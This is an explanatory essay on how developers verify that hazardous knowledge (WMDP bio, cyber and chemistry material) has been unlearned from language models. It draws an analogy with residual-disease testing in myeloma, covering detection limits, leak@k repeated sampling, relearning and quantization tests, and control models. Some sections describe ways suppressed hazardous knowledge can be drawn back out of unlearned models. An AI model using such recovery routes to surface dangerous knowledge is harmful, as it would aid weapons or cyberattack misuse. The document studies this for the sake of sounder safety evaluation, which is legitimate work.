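# Declaring dangerous knowledge removed from an AI model when the tests have limited sensitivity

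## What a removal claim says, and how cancer medicine handles a negative test

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer holds or uses some chosen knowledge. Safety is one reason developers of large language models want this, because a model that learns from a large share of the public internet also picks up material that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. After unlearning, developers test the model for residual knowledge, meaning whatever remains of the target, and often find none. If they then report that "the model no longer holds this knowledge", they are making a removal claim, which describes only the model. The statement "our tests did not detect this knowledge" also describes the tests, so a reader needs to know how small a remnant the tests could have found.

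Doctors who treat blood cancers have long faced the same decision. A patient's routine tests can all come back normal even though some cancer cells have survived treatment. These cells, called measurable residual disease (MRD), are too few for routine tests to detect but can later bring the disease back. To deal with this, laboratories state the smallest amount their test can detect, and doctors combine different kinds of test and keep testing patients who look well.

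### Dangerous knowledge and the WMDP benchmark

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, sort the material that people want removed from language models into five groups: memorised personal information, copyrighted text, false associations, backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in the training data), and hazardous knowledge, which covers biological agents, chemical synthesis, cyberattack techniques and weapons design. They think it enough for a model to stop reproducing copyrighted text, but they ask that hazardous knowledge be really absent, because a determined attacker may have a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and can work on those directly instead of asking questions.

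The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is a standard test for hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues released it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) as a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the published conference version has 3,668. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a different unlearning method, gives the split as 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The tester counts the option to which the model gives the highest score as its answer, so a model that knows nothing about the subject gets about 25% right by chance.

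WMDP measures hazardous knowledge by proxy, because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be dangerous. The experts who wrote it asked about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of the most dangerous material, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Li and colleagues also withheld 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is fair evidence that the proxy tracks hazardous knowledge, at least within the multiple-choice format. The UK government's open collection of AI tests, Inspect Evals, has since added the benchmark, and its *WMDP* page lists it as a measure of both hazardous knowledge and unlearning methods.

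Researchers interpret WMDP scores differently. Li and colleagues accept that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. They are more confident about a low score, which they take as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) say only that WMDP measures how well a model answers questions about hazardous subjects, which is different from harmful action.

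The 2024 paper also shows how a removal claim comes about. Li and colleagues built an unlearning method, called CUT in the first release and RMU in the published version, that disrupts a model's internal activations on hazardous text and preserves them on harmless text. In the first release, one small model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions, while its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. The team also used an internal-state probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from the model's activations, and it did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts that would draw out the answer produced gibberish after more than seven hours, although the team tried it on just one question per subject. From these results they concluded that the method "does not merely mask or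 hide the information superficially".

Each of those results is a negative test, and none rules out knowledge that survives in a form that a multiple-choice question, a simple classifier and one kind of prompt search all fail to reach. The models and scores are now out of date, but the same inference is still common. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) find in *Position* that recent evaluations still most often measure success by the model's failure to produce the expected answer.

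### Forget set, retain set and retrained reference

Unlearning has a precise definition, older than its use on language models, and Yoon and colleagues set it out. Call the training data D. The forget set F is the part of D that the model should lose, and the retain set R is everything else. Training a new model in the same way on R alone gives a retrained reference, which shows what true absence looks like. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models, and the definition therefore compares whole distributions of models. Unlearning is exact when

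L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R)

where Θ′ is the unlearned model, Θ_R is the retrained reference and L stands for the distribution of each. Exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models, so most work settles for an approximate version:

Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Someone has to choose both Dist, which measures the distance between the models' weights or between their behaviour, and τ, the largest distance that the claimant will tolerate.

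Under this definition, an unlearned model does not have to fail every question about the forget set. The retrained reference may get some right from what it learned elsewhere, in which case the unlearned model should too. A model that refuses every question scores zero but still does not match the reference.

For dangerous knowledge, there is usually no retrained model to serve as the reference. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, describe even partial retraining as prohibitively expensive for models with billions of parameters. Often there is no clean forget set either. Xu and colleagues point out that a fact or skill may come from training records that nobody can identify, and *ICCU* notes that the hazardous material in WMDP overlaps heavily with ordinary training data. Developers therefore run unlearning on a substitute collection of texts about the same subject. Yoon and colleagues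 conclude that WMDP measures whether a capability is suppressed, and they would reserve the word "unlearning" for cases with a defined forget set and a retrained reference. They class methods like RMU as obfuscation because these make the model unreliable on a topic without making it resemble a model that was never trained on it. Most researchers use "unlearning" more loosely. Under either usage, it helps to follow the paper's advice and check what a claim guarantees and which model is used as the standard for success.

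Some formal definitions do not clearly separate removing knowledge from failing to detect it. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, defines verification as a function V that takes the unlearned model and the forget set and returns 1 if no residual influence of the forget set is "detectable" in the model, and 0 otherwise. The function does not account for the detector's sensitivity, so a developer with a weak test can get a 1 more easily than a developer with a strong one. Xue and colleagues warn that companies could choose which verification results to show, and they cite work in which the same model passed one criterion and failed another.

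### Three claims that often run together

In its weakest sense, "removed" means that the model does not produce the knowledge when asked in the ways the testers tried. Refusal training can achieve this, and so can an output filter that leaves the weights unchanged.

A stronger claim is that the model's weights no longer contain the knowledge in any usable form. The evidence for this claim has to come from inside the model or from a comparison with a retrained reference model. Suppression is when a model stops showing knowledge that its weights still contain.

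People who worry about misuse often care most about whether the model can easily regain the knowledge. In a relearning test, the tester gives the unlearned model a little further training and sees whether the lost knowledge returns faster than a model could learn it from scratch. The post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* explains that it often does because the structure that supported the capability is still in place, and further training only has to reconnect it.

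A single model can satisfy some of these claims and fail others. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught two small language models the birthplaces of invented people and then built versions whose contents were known in advance. Some had never learned the facts. Others had learned them and then gone through unlearning that could alter only the upper layers, so the facts stayed intact in the layers below. The two kinds of model gave similar answers, but internal-state probes and relearning tests distinguished them. When Kaleem tested models that had gone through ordinary unlearning methods, the probes and relearning tests disagreed. The probes found no more in these models than in one that had never learned the facts, yet the unlearned models relearned the facts much faster than such a model learned them. The experiment establishes that a model can pass tests of its answers and internal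 states but fail a relearning test, though it used very small models and one simple kind of fact, so it cannot show how often this happens in commercial systems.

"Does not hold it" and "cannot easily regain it" are different claims, and the second is not just a stricter form of the first. A model that never held some piece of knowledge can still learn it from the right text, as Li and colleagues note about models whose developers filter hazardous material out of the training data. Speed of relearning therefore means little without a never-taught model for comparison. A model that relearns quickly may have kept a remnant of the target knowledge, or it may have kept neighbouring knowledge, such as general virology, that makes the target easy to learn.

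Shankar and colleagues use a similar scale with three steps: suppressing the behaviour, weakening the internal representation, and true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. The scale measures depth of removal and has no separate step for relearning, which they treat as one of the attacks a method should withstand. None of the methods they reviewed reached true forgetting.

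Xu and colleagues take a different route and tie the claim to the tests behind it. In their scheme a developer lists the routes p by which the knowledge could come out, the conditions a under which someone might try, and the times h at which to check. Before testing, the developer also sets a maximum residual score ε for each route. The model passes on removal if

V(p, a, h) ≤ ε(p)

for every combination on the list, where V is the measured residue. It must also keep its other abilities and change little elsewhere. A pass then supports removal for the listed routes, conditions and times, and for nothing outside them. On this view a near-chance WMDP score fills in one entry of a large table.

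### Residual disease in multiple myeloma

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies. The cancerous cells multiply in the bone marrow. Because they descend from a common ancestor, they usually release the same antibody, called the M-protein, into the blood or urine. Tartaglione, Tagliaferro and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple Myeloma Measurable Residual Disease*, describe it as the second most common blood cancer and still largely incurable. Doctors traditionally judged treatment by the level of M-protein, loose antibody fragments in the blood, and the share of plasma cells in the marrow. A patient who meets the criteria for all three measures has a complete response, commonly called complete remission.

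Most patients now get that far, but many still relapse. The traditional criteria are too coarse to distinguish a patient with almost no cancer cells left from one with many, and surviving cells can multiply. Treatment also selects for cells that withstand the drugs, and in about half of cases the cancer at relapse has different genetic features from those at diagnosis.

To look below complete response, laboratories use more sensitive assays, meaning tests that look for a defined substance or kind of cell. Three are in use or under study for myeloma:

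Flow cytometry labels marrow cells with fluorescent antibodies and checks them one at a time for combinations of markers that normal plasma cells do not carry. It gives same-day results and works without a sample from the time of diagnosis, but the marrow must be fresh. DNA sequencing identifies the antibody gene rearrangement that marks a patient's cancer at diagnosis, then checks later samples, including stored ones, for that sequence. Blood mass spectrometry looks for the particular antibody that the cancer cells release into the bloodstream, rather than the cells themselves. It spares the patient a marrow needle and allows frequent testing, but for now it complements marrow tests and does not replace them.

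The International Myeloma Working Group, which sets the criteria, defines a negative result as no detectable myeloma cells among at least 100,000 bone marrow cells. This definition includes the size of the search and does not imply a cure. Nevertheless, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the result in 2024 as an early endpoint for the accelerated approval of new myeloma drugs.

### Why a more sensitive assay may still miss a relapse

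Tartaglione and colleagues complain that the MRD literature often uses three terms interchangeably. Two of them are the limit of detection, which is the lowest level that a test can reliably distinguish from zero, and the limit of quantification, which is the lowest level that it can measure with acceptable precision. The limit of quantification is usually higher. In the standard flow cytometry protocol, it is 50 abnormal cells in ten million, while the limit of detection is 20. If a result falls between the two limits, the doctor knows that cancer cells are present but has only a rough idea of how many. Both limits are properties of the assay, and for flow cytometry and sequencing they depend directly on how many cells, or how much DNA, the laboratory examines.

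Clinical sensitivity is how well a test result identifies the patients who will relapse. The other two do not guarantee it, because even a perfect count covers only the cells in the tube. Myeloma often grows in patches, so the needle may sample an area without disease. Blood can dilute the marrow as the doctor draws it. Some patients have disease outside the marrow, where no marrow test can find it. The biology of the surviving cells also affects whether the patient relapses. A laboratory that improves its limit of detection tenfold will find rarer cells in the sample, but it still cannot detect disease in places that were not sampled.

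The same gap could also arise in unlearning. More WMDP-style questions would make the score on such questions more precise, but they would not reveal knowledge that the questions leave out or that returns only after further training. A counterpart to clinical sensitivity would have to measure how well a test result predicts whether someone later recovers the knowledge from the model.

### An analogy that needs testing

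No published work appears to apply MRD practice to machine unlearning. The closest match, *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2025), uses the similar term "residual knowledge" but does not draw on cancer testing. The term refers to a narrower effect, in which an unlearned model still recognises slightly altered versions of the forgotten examples and a retrained model does not. This finding is relevant because it shows that an unlearned model can match the retrained reference statistically and still differ from it on altered inputs. The comparison between the two fields is an analogy, so its fit has to be tested point by point.

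The comparison with cancer could fail in several places. Cancer cells can be counted, so a laboratory can state its detection limit as a number of cells per million, but there is no agreed unit for knowledge. A doctor sees only a small sample of the patient's marrow, while a developer has all of the model's weights but no reliable way to read them. Cancer cells also multiply on their own, whereas a stored model stays the same until someone trains, compresses or edits it, so nothing like a relapse can happen without that.

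## What finding nothing in a sample can rule out

A laboratory that finds no cancer cells in a marrow sample can still calculate, from just the number of cells it examined, how common cancer cells could be and go undetected. The same arithmetic applies when someone asks a language model one question many times and never gets the forbidden answer.

### The chance of seeing none

Suppose that a fraction f of a patient's marrow cells are cancerous and that the laboratory examines n cells drawn at random. Each cell has a probability of 1 − f of being healthy, so the chance that the sample contains no cancer cells is

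(1 − f)^n ≈ e^(−nf)

A sample of n cells contains nf cancer cells on average, where f is the fraction of all cells that are cancerous. If one cell in a million is cancerous and the laboratory examines three million, the average is three, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or 5%. If it examines only one million, the chance of seeing none is e^(−1), or 37%.

The formula also gives an upper limit on the true fraction when a test finds no target cells. If the fraction were higher than 3/n, there would be less than a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of n cells. Finding none in three million cells therefore limits the fraction, with 95% confidence, to at most one in a million. For 50,000 cells, the limit is about 60 in a million, or 0.006%.

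*Have we been qualifying measurable residual disease correctly?* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2023) uses the 50,000-cell case to criticise how leukaemia doctors read their results. The usual estimate is the number of cancer cells found divided by the number examined, which here gives 0%. This is a poor best guess because it is the lowest level the patient could have. The researchers propose a worst-case figure instead, which the true level has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Calculating that chance requires a starting assumption, and their formula treats every level of disease as equally likely before the test. If the laboratory finds c cancer cells among n, the worst case is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + c and 1 + n − c. One cancer cell in 50,000 gives a usual estimate of 0.002% and a worst case nearly five times as high. At levels above 0.1%, the two figures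 are usually close.

One study compared the usual estimate of remaining cancer with a worst-case estimate, using the records of 883 children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. The usual estimate was below 0.01% in 294 of them, and the laboratory had seen no cancer cells at all in 274 of those. When no cancer cells are seen, the worst-case estimate depends only on how many cells the laboratory examined. It still ranked the 294 children by time to relapse correctly in 57% of pairs, while the usual estimate did so in 50%, no better than chance. The gain is small and comes from a retrospective analysis, but it suggests that a zero from a small sample and a zero from a large one should not count as the same result. A critic, Alexander Morley, replied that the usual estimate still leads to the best decisions for patients as a group. Chen (2023), in *Response to comment on Have we been qualifying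 measurable residual disease correctly?*, disagreed and called a zero "the optimist's rosy estimate" of the true level.

### The cells and DNA behind a detection limit

Sequencing tests for myeloma need a minimum amount of DNA for the same reason. Tartaglione and colleagues say that detecting one cancer cell in a million takes about 20 micrograms. A million human cells contain about 6.6 micrograms, so 20 micrograms is the DNA of about three million cells, the number that leaves a 5% chance of a miss in the calculation above.

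The US National Center for Biotechnology Information's registry of genetic tests lists a sequencing test with a detection limit of 1.903 cancer cells per sample and a quantification limit of 2.390. The lowest frequency of cancer cells the test can detect therefore depends on how many cells the laboratory examines. It is about 0.6 in a million with three million cells and 1.9 in a million with one million.

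Flow cytometry uses higher thresholds. Its standard limits, per ten million cells, are 20 abnormal cells for detection and 50 for measuring how many there are, or two and five in a million. A single cell would be enough if the machine could recognise every cancer cell with certainty, but it identifies cells by their markers, and a few odd readings may be noise. According to *Technical Aspects of Flow Cytometry-based Measurable Residual Disease Quantification*, a paper from a European leukaemia working party, a cluster of 20 similar readings can be enough to recognise an abnormal population in a well-controlled test. Measuring the number of abnormal cells takes more readings because a random count of N typically varies by about √N, which is 14% for a count of 50. A laboratory that wants 10% needs a count of 100. The paper describes these limits as theoretical best cases, which each laboratory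 has to confirm by experiment.

A flow result can therefore be negative even when the machine detects some cancerous cells, and a negative result does not reliably exclude disease at the stated limit. If exactly two cells in a million are cancerous, a sample of ten million contains 20 on average, but by chance nearly half of such samples fall below the threshold of 20. The true level has to be about 2.8 in a million for 95% of samples to reach the threshold.

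### Small, diluted and patchy samples

The published detection limits apply to a good sample. *Comparison of NGS and MFC Methods* (Kriegsmann, Hundemer and colleagues, 2020) calculated the limits of sequencing and flow cytometry separately for each of 125 myeloma patients, using both methods on the same marrow. The median sequencing sample held 1.1 million cells and had a detection limit of 1.7 in a million, while the median flow sample held 5 million cells and had a limit of 6 in a million.

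The results depended heavily on the cut-off. At one cancer cell in 10,000, 70% of patients tested negative by sequencing and 77% by flow cytometry. At one in a million, only one patient tested negative by sequencing and none by flow cytometry. Some patients became positive at the stricter cut-off, but in 35% of cases for sequencing and 54% for flow cytometry, the laboratory could give no answer because the sample's detection limit was above the cut-off. The lowest detection limit for any flow cytometry sample was 2.2 in a million, so no patient in the study could have tested negative by that method at one in a million, even with no cancer cells in their marrow.

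Blood in the marrow sample causes a less visible error. It adds healthy cells to the count without adding marrow, so n looks larger than it is. If half of a three-million-cell sample is blood that contains no myeloma cells, the laboratory has searched only 1.5 million marrow cells. Its chance of missing disease at one in a million is then 22%, rather than the 5% it assumes. Flow cytometry can indicate dilution, because diluted samples contain too few mast cells, but Kriegsmann's team notes that sequencing cannot detect it. Pacelli, Raspadori and colleagues (2022), in *"Friends and foes" of multiple myeloma measurable/minimal residual disease evaluation*, recommend keeping the first draw from the hip for the MRD test to reduce the risk of a poor sample.

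Patchy disease is a more serious problem, because the formula holds only if every cell in the marrow is equally likely to end up in the tube. Suppose that the disease occupies a share s of the marrow and that the needle lands in a random place. The chance of seeing none becomes

(1 − s) + s·e^(−nf/s)

If one marrow cell in a million is diseased and all the diseased cells sit in a fifth of the marrow, a three-million-cell sample misses them about 80% of the time, because the needle lands in a healthy area four times out of five. Examining more cells from the same place barely changes this. Chen adds that sequencing the cells afterwards cannot make up for the doctor drawing the wrong ones.

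Latham, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Sources of error in measurement of minimal residual disease*, measured how much results depend on where the marrow is sampled. They took two samples from each side of the pelvis in 41 children with leukaemia and tested almost every sample twice. Every test was positive in 26 children and negative in 5. The other 10 had both positive and negative results, although chance near the detection limit would explain part of that. In the 29 children with enough disease to analyse, a single result typically differed from the child's average by a factor of four, and differences between the two sides accounted for about 70% of the variance. One child, whose two sides differed by a factor of about 2,700, contributed much of that variance. Without that child, a single result typically differed from the average by a factor of 2.5.

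Among children with intermediate levels of disease, 13–14% of single tests fell on the opposite side of the treatment cut-off from the child's average. An earlier study of 26 patients by van der Velden and colleagues had concluded that doctors could ignore sampling error. Latham's team argues that the earlier study's assay was too insensitive to settle the question at low levels of disease, and treats it as open at levels above one in a thousand.

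### Repeated answers as draws

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The software can take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Most unlearning benchmarks use greedy decoding, but chatbots usually draw at random, so the same question can get different answers.

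Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, propose a measure of what repeated questioning brings out. They give each answer a score S between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten material it reveals, and define

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

This is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. If the score is simply pass or fail, leak@k is the chance that at least one of the k answers leaks. When each answer leaks independently with probability p, that chance is

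1 − (1 − p)^k

The second term is the zero-count formula, with p replacing the cancerous fraction and k replacing the number of cells. A model that leaks in 1% of its answers to a question will usually look safe after one try. Over 64 independent answers, the probability that it leaks at least once is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%.

Since nobody knows p in advance, the tester generates n answers, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that leak. The estimate is then

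1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no leak. Using every set gives a steadier estimate than generating k answers once and recording the worst. The team generated 200 answers per question and reported results for up to 128.

This estimate has the same weakness as a zero cell count, because it gives zero for every k if none of the 200 answers leaks. But 200 clean answers are still compatible with a leak rate of 3/200, or 1.5%, and at that rate a model would leak at least once in 128 answers about 86% of the time. This applies to a single question, and an average over hundreds is more reliable.

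Greedy decoding cannot detect such leaks. Suppose that at the decisive point an unlearned model gives a harmless word a probability of 60% and the forbidden word 1%. Greedy decoding picks the harmless word every time, so a thousand greedy tests all produce the same clean answer. Random sampling picks the forbidden word about once in a hundred tries. The rest of the secret often follows, because the model becomes much more confident about the later sensitive tokens once the first one is out, as Reisizadeh and colleagues observed.

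### Results on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

The TOFU benchmark consists of questions about 200 invented authors, and the version in this study requires the model to forget 20 of them. A response scores 1 if it implies the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The MUSE benchmark uses news articles, and its score is the share of the words in a short correct answer that the model reproduces. GradDiff, NPO and BLUR-NPO are existing unlearning methods, and RULE is the team's own.

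| Model | TOFU, 1 answer | TOFU, worst of 128 | MUSE, 1 answer | MUSE, worst of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.835 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.15 | 0.68 |

Every method leaked more as the number of answers grew. On TOFU, though, the leakage score also rose for a reference model retrained without data on the forgotten authors, so a rising score alone does not prove that knowledge remains. The number of answers can also change how methods rank. On TOFU, LoUK leaked less than BLUR-NPO with one answer (0.049 against 0.109) but more with 128 (0.602 against 0.552). RULE did far better than the rest on TOFU, but its training targets the model's own leaking answers, and therefore the same kind of score later used to evaluate it.

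The TOFU figures also show that leak rates vary widely between questions. If every question leaked at NPO's average rate of about 21% per answer, practically all of them would leak within 128 answers. Only 75% did, so some questions must leak often and others hardly ever. The average leak rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular question, and a model with a low average could still reliably reveal a few facts.

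Leakage also depended on how freely the sampling settings allowed unlikely words. When they excluded those words, repeating questions from the TOFU benchmark exposed almost no additional information. A developer who runs the model can enforce that setting, but anyone with a copy of the weights can change it.

The team tested two methods on WMDP's biology questions. Models treated with RMU, the method published with the benchmark, leaked more with repeated sampling. The multiple-choice results are weak evidence of this, because random guessing among four options gives at least one right answer in eight tries about 90% of the time. The free-form answers, which a second language model graded for hazardous content, are better evidence. Leakage in these answers also rose clearly with repeated sampling when the sampling was more random, but there was almost none when it was less random.

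Models unlearned with NPO stayed at 26% on the multiple-choice questions no matter how many times the testers asked, because the models were damaged. They produced gibberish in free-form answers and chose "I don't know" more than 90% of the time when the testers added that option. These results come from small models with one to seven billion parameters, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current commercial systems.

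### When a test cannot fail any model

A test can also have too few items to detect anything, however much knowledge the model retains. Yang and Yeung (2026) had this problem with a test for residual knowledge in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*. They taught small models invented facts, then applied several unlearning methods to produce 820 candidate models. They measured how well each candidate predicted the facts it was meant to forget and comparison facts of the same kind that no model had learned, relative to a base model that had learned neither set. They excluded a candidate if the facts it was meant to forget ranked as clearly more familiar than the comparison facts.

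With m forgotten facts and n comparison facts, the forgotten ones can occupy C(m + n, m) sets of places in the ranking. If a candidate has truly lost the facts, all of these are equally likely. The strongest evidence a ranking can give that the candidate still knows them is every forgotten fact placing ahead of every comparison fact, which would then happen by chance with probability 1/C(m + n, m).

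With four facts of each kind there are 70 possibilities, so the strongest possible result has a 1.4% probability of being luck. That would pass the usual 5% standard for a single model. But Yang and Yeung tested candidates in groups of 16 or 20, and testing many models at once produces more false alarms, so they applied a standard correction that divides the 5% by the number of candidates. To exclude any candidate at all, the test has to satisfy

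C(m + n, m) ≥ K/α

where K is the number of candidates in the group and α is 0.05. The required number is 320 or 400, and 70 falls short of both. The test therefore excluded none of the 820 candidates, and it could not have excluded one even if the model had remembered everything.

With 16 comparison facts and the same four forgotten ones, there are 4,845 possibilities, and the test excluded 498 of the 820. Eight comparison facts would have been enough to meet the requirement. Comparison facts are easy to add because the tester only has to score them, whereas adding forgotten facts changes what the model learns.

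Meeting the requirement makes an exclusion possible, but the test may still miss a small remnant. Only 28% of the 322 candidates that passed the larger test were close enough to the never-learned level to count as equivalent to it.

### Questions that nobody asked

Testing more facts still covers only the questions on the tester's list. Yang and Yeung argue that no finite list of questions can certify removal if the tester sees only the model's answers, has no retrained model for comparison and assumes nothing about what kind of model is being tested. For any such list, a model could answer every question as if it lacked the knowledge, yet reveal it in reply to a different question. They built a crude example that sent questions naming a forgotten subject to a model that had never learned about it, and all other questions to a model that had. It passed their test in 10 of 45 settings.

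The paper's argument does not rule out certification by other means. A tester might read the weights, know how the developer trained the model, or consider only certain unlearning methods. Choosing questions at random, or in response to earlier answers, might also help.

The marrow calculation also depends on random sampling. In well-mixed marrow, the cells in the tube represent the rest because any cell could have ended up there. The questions in WMDP are not a random sample of everything an attacker might ask. Asking them repeatedly can put an upper limit on how often a model leaks dangerous knowledge in response to those questions, but not in response to others.

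### No counterpart to cells per million

Flow cytometry and sequencing detect different things, but both can give a result in cancer cells per million, so doctors can compare the two tests and apply one cut-off to both. Mass spectrometry, however, measures a protein in the blood, and Tartaglione and colleagues warn that its results are not directly comparable with measurements of tumour DNA. Feng and colleagues also point out that a cell with leukaemia markers may not be able to cause a relapse, so a count of such cells measures danger only indirectly.

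Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring dangerous knowledge. The TOFU score is the share of answers that imply the correct one, the MUSE score measures overlapping words, and the WMDP score counts correct options. Yang and Yeung use nats, which measure the probability a model gives the right answer on a logarithmic scale, with each nat representing a factor of about 2.7. These measures can't be converted into one another, and a score that works on one benchmark can mislead on another. Reisizadeh and colleagues rejected word overlap for TOFU because an answer can repeat most of the correct sentence but get the one important fact wrong. On WMDP, they found that a model can choose the wrong option and still reveal hazardous knowledge in its explanation.

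Counting questions does not measure how much knowledge remains either. A test writer can turn the same fact into one question or ten, and one missing step may matter more to an attacker than a hundred textbook facts. If a tester samples 200 answers to one question and none reveals the dangerous knowledge, the model probably reveals it in fewer than 1.5% of its answers to that question under those conditions. There is no agreed way to convert that limit into an amount of knowledge left in the weights.

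## Testing the tests on samples whose contents are known

Even without a common unit for knowledge, a tester can find out what a test can detect by running it on samples whose contents are known. A positive control is a sample that certainly contains the target, and if the test misses the target there, its negative results elsewhere mean little. A negative control certainly lacks the target, and a test that reports the target anyway gives positive results that mean little. A positive control is most informative when it holds only a trace of the target, because almost any test can find a large amount.

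### A known dose in every tube

In *Standardized Minimal Residual Disease Detection by Next-Generation Sequencing in Multiple Myeloma*, Yao, Bai and colleagues (2019) checked a commercial sequencing test on samples whose contents were known. The international criteria for myeloma require a test that can detect one cancer cell in 100,000, and no earlier study had confirmed by experiment that this test could.

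The team used marrow taken from four patients at diagnosis to identify the antibody gene sequences that marked each patient's cancer. It also had seven samples from later in their treatment. It took three one-microgram portions of DNA from each later sample and aimed for a million sequencing reads per portion. Each portion held the DNA of 170,000 to 320,000 cells.

The researchers then added two artificial pieces of DNA to every portion, each with a unique antibody gene sequence. The first, at one copy per 100,000 cells, showed whether the test could detect that level in that portion. The second, at five or ten copies per 100,000 cells, let them convert the number of reads into a number of cells. They could not do this from the reads alone, because the laboratory copies DNA many times before sequencing it and the amount of copying varies. In one portion, ten copies per 100,000 cells produced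 208 reads and the patient's cancer sequence produced 3,547. The cancer level was 3,547/208 × 10, or about 170 cells per 100,000 (0.17%). The other two portions of the same sample gave 0.027% and 0.049%, and the team reported the mean of the three, 0.082%.

Marrow from a healthy donor served as the negative control. The test found neither artificial sequence in it, but it did find one, and only one, of the patients' cancer sequences, with five reads in one portion and two in another. This was a borderline false alarm, since the test counts five identical reads as positive. Yao and colleagues suspect that the software assigned a few reads to the wrong sample, because a single real cancer cell would have produced at least 245 reads in that patient's own sample.

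The test detected the one-in-100,000 control in at least one of the three portions from each of the seven patient samples, so the team declared the sensitivity verified. Of the 21 individual portions, four gave no reads from the control and a fifth gave one read, which is below the cut-off. Chance explains much of this, because a portion with 170,000 cells holds 1.7 copies of the control on average, and about 18% of such portions hold none. Three portions together hold between five and ten copies on average, and the chance that all three hold none is below 1%. The verified sensitivity therefore applies to three portions read together, and a laboratory that runs only one cannot claim it.

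Seven successes are also few. A test that detected the control in only 65% of samples would still have a 5% chance of succeeding seven times in a row. The researchers ask for a larger study.

The added calibrating DNA also exposed a fault. One patient's two samples were both negative, but one portion of the later sample gave no reads of the added DNA, although it should have held about ten copies. Chance would almost never produce that result. Without the added DNA, the portion would have looked like any other negative result. But the researchers added it after extracting the DNA from the marrow, so it could not reveal cells lost during extraction or disease that the needle had missed.

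### Sixty models with known contents

Adding a fact to a language model requires further training, which changes the model under test, so researchers build separate models as controls. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) made 60 versions of a one-billion-parameter model, using the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. Thirty had learned about the 20 authors in the forget set and the other thirty had not. The team varied the training texts so that a measure could not succeed just by detecting familiar wording. Some of the models that knew the authors had learned from paraphrased answers or biographies, while some of the others had been trained on wrong answers or biographies of celebrities.

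The team then scored 12 measures of residual knowledge on two qualities. The first, faithfulness, is how well a measure separates the two groups. Its score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. A perfect measure has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Robustness is whether a low score on an unlearned model holds up when someone changes the model. One change was quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely. Since this adds no knowledge, a score that rises afterwards suggests that the measure had missed something. The other change was a relearning test, in which the score should rise no faster than it does in the retrained reference. If m is the score before a change and m′ the score after it, the two robustness scores are

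Q = min(m/m′, 1) for quantization

R = min(Δ_ref/Δ_unl, 1) for relearning

where Δ is the rise in score during relearning, in the reference and in the unlearned model. The team drew on about 400 unlearned models. For each measure, it left out models that had lost more than 20% of their general ability and models that the measure itself still classed as knowing the authors. It combined the results with the harmonic mean, which stays low if any one part is low.

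Extraction strength came first, with 0.85 overall. It measures how much of the correct answer the tester must supply before the model completes the rest without a mistake. Exact memorisation came second, with 0.80. It is the share of words in the correct answer that the model predicts when given all the words before each one. The truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer, separated the two groups best, with a faithfulness of 0.95, but it scored only 0.73 overall because its relearning score was 0.43.

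Membership inference tests use a model's confidence to estimate whether a text was in its training data. Three of the four in the comparison had a faithfulness of 0.92 or 0.93, but low robustness kept the overall scores of all four between 0.61 and 0.71. Word overlap with the correct answer had a faithfulness of 0.79, which means that in about a fifth of pairs, a model that had never learned about the authors scored higher than one that had.

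All 60 control models had either learned the facts in the ordinary way or never been exposed to them. None had suppressed knowledge, the case a removal claim most needs to rule out. The robustness scores are meant to cover that case, but they rely on models whose true contents nobody knows, and they treat fast relearning as the sign that knowledge was still there.

### Twenty measures and a different ranking

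Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, applied the design to 20 measures, again with 30 models of each kind, and used 150 unlearned models for the robustness scores. They objected that the earlier formulas penalise only a rise in score. Quantization can make a model write worse, which lowers its word overlap whatever it knows, and the earlier formula gives full marks for that. Their version penalises a change in either direction:

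Q = 1 − |m′ − m| / (|m′| + |m|)

The relearning formula has the same shape, with Δ_unl and Δ_ref in place of m′ and m.

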